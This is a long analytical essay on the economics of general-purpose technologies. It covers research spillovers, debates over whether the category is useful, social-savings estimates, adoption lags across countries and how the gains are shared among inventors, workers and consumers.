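Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the benefit of shared ideas from the loss of sales to rivals by measuring how close American firms were in technology and in the market. Firms were close in technology if they patented in the same fields, and close in the market if they sold the same kinds of product. Two firms can be close in technology without competing for customers, so the benefit can be measured without the loss of sales.

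They found that the benefits were larger than the losses, and that the social return to research was at least twice the private return, a ratio similar to the one in Mansfield's much smaller set of case studies. They used changes in federal and state tax incentives to get closer to cause and effect, because these changes alter how much research firms do for reasons mostly unrelated to how promising their ideas are. They also found that research by smaller firms had lower social returns, because they tend to work in technical niches where fewer others can use the results.

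The result supports the general claim that firms do too little research, but it provides little evidence about general-purpose technologies. A chipmaker and a bank patent in different fields, if the bank patents at all, so this method would place them far apart and assign almost no spillover between them. Yet Bresnahan and Trajtenberg model exactly this kind of relationship.

Making computers useful takes a lot of practical know-how, which is unlikely to appear in any patent but moves with workers when they change jobs. Tambe and Hitt (2014) studied this knowledge in *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth*, using a database of online résumés to trace where firms hired their information technology workers from.

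Firms were more productive when they hired these workers from companies that had invested heavily in information technology. Over about two decades, such hiring contributed 20 to 30 per cent as much to productivity growth as firms' own investment in the technology did. The movement of workers also explained most of the advantage of being near other firms that used the technology heavily.

Good companies may simply hire from other good companies, in which case the new workers may not be the cause of the gain. Tambe and Hitt found no such pattern for workers in other occupations, which makes this explanation less likely. It is harder to say how much of the gain is a spillover in the strict sense. If a firm pays an experienced programmer more for what she learned in her last job, part of the benefit goes to her, and the firm has paid for it.

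Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring how co-invention spreads. It tracks know-how passing between computer users, but does not show whether that know-how gave chipmakers a reason to improve their chips.

### What a direct test would need

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's growth equation includes a term for the interaction between general research and research in application sectors. Suppose an industry's productivity grows by 1 per cent a year when there is little research of either kind. More general research alone, such as research on chips, raises this to 1.4 per cent, and more research in the industry alone raises it to 1.3 per cent. If the two effects are independent, doing both should give 1.7 per cent. Innovational complementarity predicts more than that, say 2 per cent, and the interaction term is used to test for the extra 0.3 points.

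This question can't be answered with citation counts, because they don't measure research spending or productivity. The spillover studies measure productivity but don't divide research into general and specific. The best evidence on one half of the question is still the response to the licensing of the transistor patents in 1952, which Nagler and colleagues suggest helped to start the feedback loop between general and specific inventions. Their evidence is about the first step, from the transistor to its new uses. It doesn't show how much those uses then raised the return to improving transistors, or whether the response was stronger in industries that were already doing more research.

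National figures on research and productivity would probably not be enough, even if someone assembled them. In theory, each side invests more when the other does, so the two kinds of spending should rise and fall together. If they moved exactly together, the interaction term would be the same as the square of either one. Economists could not then tell whether the two kinds of spending complement each other or research on chips becomes more productive at a larger scale.

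To separate them, a researcher would need one change that affected general research without directly affecting the application sectors, and another that affected research in only some of those sectors. An event like the 1952 licensing could provide the first, and differences in tax incentives like those Bloom and colleagues used could provide the second. The researcher would then test whether industries with cheaper research gained more from the improvement in the general technology. The test would have to cover the technology's early decades, because Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected the interaction to weaken as the technology matured.

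Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also hoped to do a smaller study. They had collected extensive data on microcomputers and wanted to work out how much of the gain to buyers came from the computer makers' own advances and how much from better components. Similar studies of several industries would supply many of the numbers that a direct test needs, without requiring figures for the whole economy.

Data on what users spend on co-invention would be the hardest to collect, because research statistics miss most of it. A test that left out this spending would understate research in application sectors, especially in the industries that had changed the most.

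## Is the category of general-purpose technology useful?

The category is useful for identifying technologies that prompt invention in many industries, but it is a poor guide to which inventions raised productivity most. Some economic historians would drop it. Field (2011), in *A Great Leap Forward*, argued that it may obscure more than it clarifies. Bekar and colleagues treat Field as representative of the historians' criticisms and answer his main arguments. Their answers deal with most of his examples, but some of these answers make the category harder to test.

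### Do steam, electricity and computing belong together?

Field doubted that the histories of steam, electricity and computing are similar enough to justify a common category. Bekar and colleagues reply that every useful abstraction ignores differences. When economists study competition, they group firms into categories such as monopoly and oligopoly and ignore most of what happens inside the firms. These categories help to explain how firms behave, even though the number of firms in an industry varies almost continuously and little changes between 19 firms and 20. Technologies likewise range from the very specific to the very general, with general-purpose technologies at the general end, so some cases will always be borderline.

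Borderline cases don't make the category useless, just as they don't make the category of monopoly useless, but the comparison is imperfect. The number of firms is a single scale, whereas a general-purpose technology has to do well on several. In a 2004 conference paper, Jovanovic and Rousseau compared electricity and information technology on three of them. They found that electricity was more pervasive, while information technology improved faster and prompted more innovation. The ranking of the two clearest modern cases therefore depends on the scale. Researchers could set a minimum for each scale, but the number of technologies that qualified would depend on where they set it.

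Economists keep the category of monopoly because it predicts higher prices. The most distinctive prediction about general-purpose technologies is that there is feedback between general and specific invention, but nobody has tested this directly. The concept is useful in growth models, as Bekar and colleagues point out, but that doesn't show that the models describe the world.

In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reinterpret a 2005 study of internet use at 86,879 American workplaces to show what the category explains and what it misses. Workplaces in large cities were more likely to use internet software that takes expertise to set up, as one would expect if co-invention is easier where skilled people are nearby. But email and web browsing were somewhat more common elsewhere, probably because remote firms gained more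 from cheap communication. This second pattern depends on what the internet in particular does, so one could not have predicted it from steam or electricity.

Mokyr objects that the broad lists mix two kinds of technology. Electric power and microprocessors are inputs into many other products, while a printing press makes one kind of product that has many uses. A category limited to inputs would be more coherent and closer to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, in which industries base their own inventions on an input they buy. It would still include steam, electricity and computing, but probably not the printing press.

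### Single-purpose inventions with large effects

Field's other examples are the cotton gin and the felt-tip pen. The gin only separated cotton fibre from seed, but it arguably had a large effect on productivity. The pen has many uses but was only a small improvement on earlier pens. Bekar and colleagues exclude the pen because it has close substitutes.

Felt-tip pens are better excluded from the category because they lack innovational complementarity, which is the core of the theory. Hardly anyone invents anything new because the pens have improved. Excluding them because they have good substitutes is less convincing, since that rule is disputed and could exclude too much. It could exclude steam, for example, because water power was a good substitute in many British factories until about 1830.

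Bekar and colleagues concede, in discussing the cotton gin, that other inventions can have some of the same effects as general-purpose technologies. Their effects can even be larger. Leunig and Voth (2011), in *Spinning Welfare*, report that the inflation-adjusted cost of turning a pound of raw cotton into yarn in Britain fell from 107 pence in 1784 to under 13 in 1820. That is a fall of about 6 per cent a year. Their figures imply that spinning made up about 2.4 per cent of GDP in 1820, so cheaper spinning added very roughly 0.14 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.01 to 0.02 points a year in the same period. Machines that only spun cotton therefore seem to have contributed at least seven times as much as the steam engine.

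Growth can also come from many small advances at once. *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997) cites research by the economic historian Peter Temin showing that Britain led in many minor industries, such as rope, buttons, paper and pins, as well as in cotton and iron. Field argues that American innovation was very rapid in the 1930s, partly because privately funded research and development had matured. General-purpose technologies may still exist, but an economist who looked only at them would miss a lot of growth.

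### Which invention was decisive?

Historians also complain that economists credit the wrong inventions. David and Wright call the electric dynamo a general-purpose technology. Field replies that engineers had been developing dynamos for decades, and that the critical invention for commercial electric power was the steam turbine. Bekar and colleagues admit that their earlier book appears to overemphasize the practical dynamo of 1867. They now say that no single device was critical, because the technology is a body of knowledge that keeps evolving.

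Field's alternative also has a problem, because commercial electric power came well before the steam turbine. Edison's Pearl Street station opened in 1882, and according to the magazine Invention & Technology, large power stations normally used engine-driven dynamos until steam turbines arrived after 1900. Turbines may still have been critical in making power cheap enough for most factories.

Treating a general-purpose technology as a body of knowledge avoids a pointless search for one decisive machine, but researchers still have to decide which knowledge belongs to it. Bekar and colleagues include the generator in electricity but exclude the turbine that drives it, which they call a complementary technology. Choices like this can change a study's results. For example, steam's measured contribution to British growth is much larger if the study counts railways and steamships as well as stationary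 engines.

### Should the definition include effects on the whole economy?

Jovanovic and Rousseau define a general-purpose technology partly by its lasting effect on the whole economy, while Bekar and colleagues leave such effects out of their definition. Suppose that ten technologies are widely used, keep improving and prompt invention in many industries, and that growth surges after four of them. If the definition leaves out economy-wide effects, surges follow 40 per cent of general-purpose technologies. If it requires a surge, only four technologies qualify and the figure is 100 per cent. The figure would still be 100 per cent if growth had surged after only one of the ten, so the claim that general-purpose technologies raise growth would be circular. Requiring a surge would also make it impossible to classify a new technology until its effects had appeared, which might take decades.

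The circular definition would exclude lasers, which spread widely but fitted easily into the existing economy. A shop could install a laser scanner at its existing checkout, whereas a factory had to be rebuilt to get the most out of electric motors. This suggests that disruption depends on how much users have to reorganise. To test that hypothesis, economists need cases like lasers in the sample. Railways, iron steamships and biotechnology would also be useful, since none of them clearly brought a slowdown followed by a surge.

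The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because Jovanovic and Rousseau's 2004 criteria don't include aggregate growth. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg likewise treat economy-wide productivity gains as a consequence of meeting the three criteria.

Bekar and colleagues' definition still depends partly on effects, because one of its six characteristics is that some of the inventions a technology enables transform economic, political or social life. They don't say which laser-dependent inventions did this, although fibre-optic communication is a plausible candidate. A widely used technology would not qualify if none of the inventions it enabled had such an effect, so the definition still favours disruptive technologies. Dropping this characteristic would make the definition more consistent with their argument.

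### What could count against membership?

If growth effects are not part of the definition, productivity figures can't show that a technology is not general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues also reject patents as evidence that a technology is not general-purpose. Ristuccia and Solomou found no general productivity boost from electric power, and they suspect that the theory either describes a class of technologies that doesn't exist or repeats truisms about big inventions.

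Bekar and colleagues defend their position with an example from the philosopher Karl Popper. Finding an angel would prove the statement "angels exist", but failing to find one can't disprove it, because there might be one somewhere else. By contrast, anyone can test the statement "a visible angel is in this room" by looking. They argue that "electricity is a general-purpose technology" is normally like "angels exist", because evidence can prove it but a failure to find evidence can't disprove it.

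This argument doesn't work for Bekar and colleagues' own definition, which requires that a technology have no close substitutes. One close substitute is enough to show that a technology fails this requirement, though no search can completely prove that a technology meets it. Bekar and colleagues rule out felt-tip pens and screws by pointing to substitutes, which they say is possible because the uses of pens and screws are limited enough to list. But nobody needs a complete list of a technology's uses to find a substitute for it in the important ones.

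For the other characteristics, the weight of a failed search depends on how likely it was to find evidence if it existed. Suppose that a general-purpose technology prompts inventions in at least half of the industries that use it. A historian studies ten of these industries, picked at random, and would notice such inventions in four out of five cases where they exist. The chance of finding none is then at most 0.6 per cent, so finding none would be strong evidence against membership. If the historian used only patents, and these revealed one case in ten, the chance of finding none could be as high as 60 per cent. This is reason enough to discount the patent study in which electricity scored badly, without a special rule about existence claims.

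Bekar and colleagues accept that membership becomes "dubious" if nobody can find evidence for all six characteristics. Their method is to list supporting examples for each characteristic. For the three-masted sailing ship, these include joint-stock companies and marine insurance, which helped merchants finance risky voyages. They even include the science of magnetism. Columbus's navigators found that their compasses drifted from true north, and compass variation became a serious problem for later sailors. In 1600 William Gilbert proposed that the earth was a giant magnet, which Bekar and colleagues consider an enormous step towards practical electricity.

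With four centuries of hindsight, one could probably list many industries and inventions that drew on the mechanical clock too. A more convincing test would set the number required in advance, then apply the same procedure to ordinary technologies of the same age. Feldman and Yoon took a step toward this by using a control group for the Cohen–Boyer patents. If ordinary technologies did as well on such a test as the supposed general-purpose ones, that would cast doubt on the category's usefulness.

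### Macroinventions and techno-economic paradigms

Mokyr's macroinventions are radical breakthroughs, whatever their range of uses. Bekar and colleagues find the category too broad for their purposes because it includes spectacles, the bicycle and the hot-air balloon. But macroinventions are the better category for studying where radically new ideas come from. In his review of *Economic Transformations*, Mokyr welcomed the book's distinction between inventions that are radical in their use and those that are radical in their technology. The printing press was radical in its use, since it recombined known techniques and descended partly from the minting of coins. X-rays and smallpox vaccination were radical in their technology, since they had no obvious ancestors.

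Whether an invention is radical is a poor guide to how widely it will spread. Hot-air balloons were radical but never had many uses. The microprocessor combined on one chip functions that engineers could already perform with several, and it went into thousands of products. The category of general-purpose technology is more helpful than that of radical invention for explaining why so many industries started inventing at the same time.

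In 1988, the economists Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez proposed a much larger unit, the techno-economic paradigm, which is a cluster of key technologies together with the structures that support them. Perez later described five technological revolutions since 1771. In each, speculative investment pays for new industries and infrastructure, and a bubble often bursts. The technologies then spread more widely as institutions adapt.

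This approach explains financial booms better than Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, which has no market for savings. It also suits periods when many changes happened at once, as electric motors, assembly lines and more selective hiring did in American factories in the 1920s. Someone studying the whole paradigm doesn't have to separate their effects.

Researchers can't use the paradigm to tell what difference any one part of it made. Bekar and colleagues consider it useful for history but far too broad to be the basis of a formal growth model. Five revolutions, dated with hindsight, are also very few cases for testing a theory of recurring cycles.

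### Social savings

Economists can also do without categories and estimate what each invention was worth. The social saving from an invention is the extra cost of doing the same things without it:

$$SS = (P_0 - P_1)\,Q_1$$

Here $P_0$ is the price before the invention, and $P_1$ and $Q_1$ are the price and quantity afterwards. Robert Fogel developed the method to value American railways.

Leunig and Voth estimated the social saving from Henry Ford's moving assembly line. The average price of a car in the United States, in 1908 dollars, fell from \$2,126 in 1908 to \$317 in 1923, when Americans bought 3.6 million cars. The social saving comes to 14.7 per cent of GDP, although car sales were only 2.6 per cent of GDP. The social saving from mechanised cotton spinning in Britain was 17.6 per cent of GDP in 1820, with more than half of the benefit going to foreign buyers. Both figures are higher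 than those for railways.

These figures are upper bounds. Most people who bought a car for \$317 would not have paid \$2,126, so they gained less than \$1,809 each. Only 64,000 cars were sold in 1908. If demand rose in a straight line as the price fell, the gain to buyers was about 7.5 per cent of GDP. Leunig and Voth's main estimates of the gain to consumers are lower still, at around 2 per cent for the assembly line and 6 per cent for cotton spinning.

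Social savings are the best of these approaches for comparing inventions that made existing products cheaper, and they can show the importance of single-purpose inventions that a list of general-purpose technologies would leave out. They work badly when there was no earlier way to do the same thing, since nobody can say, for example, what it would cost to run today's computers without electricity.

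Social-saving estimates also don't distinguish an invention whose benefits are nearly exhausted from one that will lead to many others. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the general-purpose category to make this distinction. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it was spreading. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed higher, but the light bulb no longer made it grow faster. Baily and colleagues expect general-purpose technologies to affect growth for longer, partly because they lead to further inventions. A light bulb and an electric motor could therefore have had the same social saving in 1920 but very different effects over the next 20 years.

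## Why do some firms and countries gain sooner than others?

The firms and countries that gain early from a general-purpose technology are mostly those that can easily reorganise around it. Access explains less than it used to, because new technologies now reach poor countries only a few years after rich ones. But countries still differ widely in how much they use a technology once it arrives, and firms that buy the same computers get very different results.

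### Why large computer users were slow to switch

In the late 1980s, large American organisations ran payrolls, bank accounts and reservations on mainframes. The programs were hard to use and change, and almost everyone complained about them. Client/server computing looked like a better way to split the work, with personal computers on people's desks and shared machines, called servers, that store the data. Technologists expected organisations to switch fairly quickly.

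Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, followed 12,545 sites that had a mainframe in 1989, more than half of the national total. By 1994 about 60 per cent had added hardware that could work as a server, but only 15 per cent had removed their last mainframe. (A fifth of the sites dropped out of the survey along the way, so both figures are probably a little low.)

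Managers at each site named about thirty important programs, which showed what the site used its computers for and who had written the software. The sites with the most complicated systems switched last, even though they had the most to gain, so benefits alone didn't determine when a site switched. Sites that did scientific calculations started earliest, because a program that simulates the weather, for example, isn't tied to many people's jobs. Banks, insurers and local governments were among the slowest.

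Bresnahan and Greenstein attribute why some firms and countries gain sooner than others to the cost of co-invention. For example, a bank that replaces the system behind its cash machines also has to rework the procedures that developed around the old one.

A made-up example shows why the user with more to gain may wait longer. Suppose switching would save a bank \$2 million a year but cost \$12 million now, and the cost falls by a quarter each year as better tools appear. Waiting a year cuts the cost by \$3 million and forgoes only \$2 million in savings, so the bank waits. It switches after two years, when another year's delay would cut the cost by only \$1.7 million. A laboratory that would save \$0.5 million a year at a cost of \$1 million switches immediately.

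Sites that relied heavily on the mainframe maker's own software started moving off mainframes later, but they were no later to remove their last one. Programs from independent firms, often small ones that could not profitably rewrite them for the new systems, delayed the removal of the last mainframe. Many people nevertheless blamed IBM and other mainframe makers for trapping their customers.

Sites with a lot of in-house software started later if that software was complex, but again they finished no later than others. Others blamed delays on companies' computing departments protecting their own power, but such departments would presumably have delayed the finish too.

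Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred the cost of co-invention from the kind of software a site used, and did not measure it directly. Early client/server systems were also less reliable than mainframes, so some complex sites, such as banks that couldn't tolerate frequent failures, may have been waiting for a better product. The study tracks hardware, so it doesn't show how much productivity rose at the sites that switched.

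### Computers, skilled workers and teams

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested whether firms gain from computers mainly when they also reorganise work and employ skilled people. According to the 1999 working-paper version, they matched data on computer hardware at about 400 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 with a survey of personnel managers in 1995 and 1996. The survey asked about workers' skills, whether teams managed themselves, and whether workers decided the pace and method of their own work.

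Billing shows why computers, skilled staff and the authority to make decisions might go together. Early billing programs sent customers demands for \$0.00, which few human clerks would have done. Programmers could fix the software, but a firm could also let clerks overrule such errors. Computers also store every customer's payment history, which is useful only if someone can interpret it and has the authority to act on it.

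The working paper divides firms at the midpoint on each measure and compares firms with the same amounts of labour and capital. Firms with above-average computing and skills produced over 4 per cent more than firms below average on both. Firms above average on only one produced less than those below average on both. The pattern was the same for skills and team-based work. For computers and team-based work, having one without the other brought a small gain that could easily be due to chance.

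A firm with old methods, few computers and less skilled staff may be making a reasonable choice, because changing only some of these could leave it worse off. It has to change several things together, and rivals can't easily see how a firm has done this. The working paper mentions a manufacturer that had several mistakes and reversals before its computerised factory ran smoothly. It then painted the factory's windows black so that competitors couldn't copy what it had done.

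The survey recorded skills and work organisation only once, at the end of the period, so it can't show that reorganisation came before the gains. Good managers might also buy computers, hire well and run productive firms for unrelated reasons, though this doesn't easily explain why firms strong on only one measure did worse than firms strong on neither. Part of the 4 per cent may also be a return on earlier investment in reorganisation that wasn't counted.

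Firms can get some of the skills they need from the local labour market. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Dranove and colleagues, which found that hospitals in cities with many health technology workers were more likely to cut their costs after adopting electronic medical records, though only after several years. Where such workers were scarce, hospitals that adopted the records still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years later.

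### Each technology's own benefit

Agrawal and colleagues argue that economists have paid too much attention to the cost of adjusting to general-purpose technologies and too little to what each technology does. The internet makes communication cheaper, while artificial intelligence makes prediction cheaper. The particular benefit of each technology determines who gains most from it and what its users have to reorganise.

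In the study of American workplaces that Agrawal and colleagues reinterpret, the need for expertise favoured large cities, while cheap communication favoured smaller places. Both forces affected software that connected workplaces and required expertise. This software was not consistently more common in large cities or in smaller places, so the two forces seem to have roughly cancelled out.

Their example for artificial intelligence is the diagnosis of heart attacks. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital, and it predicted better than the doctors which patients needed treatment. A doctor who suspects a heart attack can order a stress test for about \$4,000, or go straight to a more invasive procedure, catheterisation, for about \$28,000. Agrawal and colleagues then worked out, with rough numbers chosen for illustration, what doctors and hospital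 administrators would each prefer:

| Predicted chance of a heart attack | Doctors prefer | Administrators prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Sending the patient home | Sending the patient home |
| 15% | Stress test | Stress test |
| 50% | Stress test | Catheterisation |
| 99% | Catheterisation | Catheterisation |

Without the model, patients have an estimated risk of around 15 per cent, and everyone agrees on the stress test. A better prediction raises the estimate for some of them to 50 per cent, where the two sides disagree about it. The hospital may then need new billing rules or legal protection for doctors before it can use the prediction fully, and it might decide that doing so isn't worth the conflict. An internet connection raises different problems. An insurer that starts selling online, for instance, has to stop independent agents from offering those customers a competitor's policy.

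The internet evidence supports the argument reasonably well. The hospital example shows only that better predictions could cause conflict, because its numbers are invented and no hospital in it has tried to reorganise.

### How long technologies take to reach a country

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average was 45 years. In a 2008 draft, the average was 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so lags varied widely. The results aren't only about general-purpose technologies, because the 15 include steelmaking and medical techniques as well as electricity and computers.

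Comin and Hobijn inferred the lags from the shape of each country's growth in use. In their model, productivity rises quickly just after a technology arrives, because each new version adds a lot to the few already there. Growth then slows to its long-run rate. If growth in a country's telephone use is still slowing towards that rate, telephones probably arrived recently. This method gave plausible and precise estimates for about two-thirds of the 1,278 combinations of technology and country in the draft.

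Newer technologies arrived faster throughout the two centuries, a trend that began long before the internet or the expansion of trade after 1945. Japan's rise from the late nineteenth century and the later rise of the East Asian "Tigers" both coincided with large cuts in their adoption lags. The draft attributes at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to these lags.

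An earlier version from 2006, which covers 21 countries since 1870, reports that where adoption lags matter, low education and a lack of openness to trade largely determine them. But late adoption isn't always a mistake. Stokey (2018) points out that many new technologies replace labour with capital, so they presumably pay off sooner where wages are high.

### Faster arrival, wider gaps

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) distinguishes when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country then uses it, after adjusting for income. New technologies have been reaching poor countries with a shorter lag behind rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use has widened.

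Their 2017 manuscript covers 25 technologies and 139 countries. It compares 17 rich "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan, with the rest of the world. Its trend lines imply roughly the following:

| Year of invention | Lag, Western countries | Lag, other countries | Use in other countries, relative to Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
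| 1970 | 12 years | 16 years | 26% |

This can widen income gaps. Suppose that full use of a technology doubles a country's income and that partial use brings a proportional share of the gain. Two countries start with an income of 100. The 1820 technology raises the Western country's income to 200, and for 42 years it is twice as rich as the other. The other country then adopts the technology but uses it 55 per cent as much, so its income rises to 155 and the Western country is 1.3 times as rich.

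The 1970 technology raises the Western country's income from 200 to 400. It reaches the other country just four years later but raises income there by only 26 per cent, from 155 to 195. The Western country ends up about twice as rich. Both countries now have the technology, so no later arrival will narrow the gap, and low use can continue indefinitely.

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated trends in technology adoption into a growth model, it reproduced about three-quarters of the increase. Delays in adopting new technologies explain a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and differences in how much countries used them explain the divergence in the twentieth.

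The estimates account for the effect of low income on technology use by assuming that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. When Comin and Mestieri instead estimated how strongly demand responds to income, the yearly decline in relative use shrank only from 0.50 to 0.44 per cent. A more serious problem is that the "Western" group consists of countries that are rich today. Countries that used new technologies heavily and became rich tend to end up in this group, which makes divergence more likely to appear.

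Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why use diverged. Differences between firms are probably part of the reason. *Recent Advances in the Empirics of Organizational Economics* reports that average management is poorer in Brazil and India largely because of a long tail of badly managed firms that barely exists in the United States. It also finds that competition seems to improve management. In the French cotton industry, productivity rose largely because bad mills closed. An economy where badly managed firms survive could have a technology for decades and still use it badly.

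### Does wide training matter more than invention?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applied similar reasoning to competition between great powers in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country gets ahead by spreading general-purpose technologies through its whole economy, rather than by dominating the newest industries, as is commonly thought. This takes decades, he says, and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians, because the few outstanding scientists who can make a breakthrough can't install it in every factory.

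Ding bases this mainly on three cases. In the first Industrial Revolution, France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had the advantage in skilled mechanics that Mokyr also describes. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely, helped by broad training in mechanical engineering. From the 1960s to the 1990s, Japan became a leader in consumer electronics and memory chips, but it did not overtake the United States as many people had expected. Ding attributes this largely to America's larger supply of software engineers and its wider use of computers.

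The Japanese case best distinguishes the two views, because Japan did well in prominent new industries and still didn't take the lead. But Japan's property and stock-market bubble collapsed around 1990, and its workforce was ageing. The United States in 1900 also had a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources. With only three cases, nobody can say how much of the result came from training.

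A country may also have more engineers because a technology has already spread there, since universities open engineering departments when employers are already hiring engineers. Another problem is that a theory is easier to fit to history if its author can choose which general-purpose technology counts. Ding's American case relies mainly on machine tools, whereas the large productivity gains from factory electrification came after 1914, when his period ends.

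Invention is also hard to separate completely from diffusion. Inventing a technology brings in profits, attracts skilled people and lets a government withhold the technology from rivals. But Lo and Sutthiphisal's study of crossover inventions suggests that users can do well without being close to the original inventors. Ding is probably right that leadership in invention isn't enough, but the evidence that training matters more than invention is weaker.

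### What spreads by itself

Products that people can use without changing much else tend to spread with little help. Email reached small towns as easily as cities. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the internet reached the average country in their sample six years after its invention. But the average country then used it about 47 per cent as intensively as the Western group did. Their income comparison ends in 2000, so it leaves out much of the later spread of mobile phones and internet access in poor countries.

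Use is lower still for some technologies that depend heavily on infrastructure or services. The figure for cars is 27 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for mail and 83 per cent for cotton spindles. Cars need roads, and buyers often need credit. A government that wants people to benefit from cars may therefore do more by building roads than by making cars easier to import. The same reasoning applies to electricity grids. However, such comparisons can't show how much a particular investment would raise use.

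The case for investing in skills is stronger, because skills matter in the studies of both firms and countries. But the American firms with skilled workers and few computers did worse than those with few of either, so training people for a technology their employers don't use may achieve little. Reorganising work is mostly up to firms, but governments can make it more likely by keeping markets open to competition and trade, which gives badly run firms a reason to change and lets better ones replace them.

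## Do workers, owners and consumers share the gains?

Consumers receive most of the value of new technology through lower prices, but wages can lag behind output for decades, and people whose skills a machine replaces may never recover. Factory owners can gain at workers' expense even if the inventors of their machines earn almost nothing, so the inventors' share doesn't show what happens to wages. The length of any loss also matters, because a worker can wait out a lag of five years but not one of forty, which is a whole working life.

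### How much do inventors keep?

An invention that cuts costs must either lower prices or raise profits. The economist William Nordhaus used this idea to estimate that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of innovation between 1948 and 2001, as the National Bureau of Economic Research reported in *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004).

Nordhaus looked at profits above the normal return to investment and risk-taking. Let $g$ be the yearly productivity growth that comes from innovation, $c$ the share of the new value that innovators capture in the first year, and $d$ the yearly rate at which their advantage erodes as patents expire and rivals catch up. As a share of sales, these extra profits settle at roughly

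$$m = \frac{c\,g}{d}$$

Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture 7 per cent of the value of their innovations in the first year and lose 20 per cent of their advantage each year. With productivity growth of 1 per cent, their extra profits are then about a third of one per cent of sales. If they instead captured half the value at first and lost a tenth of their advantage each year, productivity growth of 2 per cent would give them extra profits of 10 per cent of sales. That would be half of the return to capital in an economy where capital is worth two years' output and earns 10 per cent.

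Over an invention's whole life the innovator's share is below 7 per cent, because the advantage fades while customers go on benefiting. If the benefit is permanent and $r$ is the discount rate, the share is

$$\frac{c\,r}{r+d}$$

This gives 2.2 per cent when $r$ is about 9 per cent and 1.4 per cent when $r$ is 5 per cent, so the figure depends on how heavily one discounts the future.

During the boom in technology shares from 1995 to 2000, the value of computing, software and telecommunications firms rose by about \$6 trillion. Faster productivity growth could justify such a rise if the firms kept 90 per cent of the value they created. Using his own estimates of the share that firms keep, Nordhaus found that it justified a rise of only \$400 billion, and he suspected that investors had overestimated this share.

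The 2.2 per cent figure averages across very different industries. A drug company with a strong patent may keep much of its drug's value, while almost nobody can charge for a better way to forecast the weather. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) extended the estimates to major industries and still found that innovators kept a tiny fraction of the value of their innovations.

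The figure also understates an inventor's whole reward because it leaves out the normal return on research spending and the salaries of researchers. Productivity growth probably includes gains from public research and foreign ideas that no American firm could have charged for. For a typical private research project, the share may be much higher. In Mansfield's case studies, the median return was 25 per cent for the innovator and 56 per cent for society. These returns imply that innovators kept about a third of the value above a normal return of 10 per cent, though most of the projects were successful.

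A low share for inventors spreads the benefits widely but prevents some worthwhile inventions. Suppose inventors collect 12 per cent of an invention's value, and two inventions would each cost \$10 million to develop. One is worth \$100 million, so its inventor collects \$12 million and goes ahead, and customers get the other \$88 million. The other is worth \$60 million but would bring its inventor only \$7.2 million, so nobody develops it and society misses a net gain of \$50 million. The hope of fame may persuade some inventors to go ahead anyway, as the economics blog Marginal Revolution suggested in *The returns from innovation* (2004). Letting inventors charge more would also help, but for a general-purpose technology, higher prices would discourage invention in the sectors that apply it.

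### Why adaptable workers gain most

Most consumers also work, and a technology that lowers the prices they pay can also change what they earn. In the United States, the ratio of men's pay near the top of the wage distribution to men's pay near the bottom rose by 40 per cent between 1963 and 1995. At least half of the increase in inequality was among men with similar education and experience. *General Purpose Technology and Wage Inequality* (Aghion, Howitt and Violante, 2002) presents a model in which a general-purpose technology causes this kind of increase in inequality.

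People in the model work for two periods of about 25 years each. Better machines arrive every period, in one of two sectors by turns. All young workers can use the newest machines, but older workers can switch to them only if they are adaptable, which depends on schooling and luck. When firms can convert some of their old machines to the new technology, an older worker who is able to switch earns $R$ times as much as one who isn't:

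$$R = (1+\gamma)\,\frac{1+\tau\eta}{1+\eta}\,\kappa^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the proportional improvement in the new machines and $\eta$ is the extra output from a period of experience. A fraction $\tau$ of that experience remains useful on the next generation of machines, and a fraction $\kappa$ of an old machine survives conversion. Capital's share of income is $\alpha$.

A more general technology raises both $\tau$ and $\kappa$. Someone who can use a database in one industry can use one in another, and new software can update an old machine. Both changes widen the gap, because adaptable workers bring more of their experience with them and have more equipment to work with.

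Aghion and colleagues fitted the model to American data. Raising $\tau$ from 0.68 to 0.94 and $\kappa$ from 0.34 to 0.37 increases $R$ from about 1.65 to 1.9, and most of the increase comes from skills. They chose these values to reproduce the observed rise in inequality, so the exercise gives an upper limit on what greater generality could have contributed. The model also predicts the growth in schooling fairly well, which gives it some independent support.

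The model gives no firm reason to expect the gap to close. If firms can't convert old machines, inequality peaks during the transition and then partly falls back, because the first workers to switch have more equipment as well as better equipment until the other sector catches up. This decline is slow, since each period in the model lasts 25 years. In the version that fits the American data, firms do convert old machines, and the gap jumps to a higher level and stays there. More schooling can narrow the gap by making more people adaptable, but only if firms can't convert their machines and schooling responds strongly enough.

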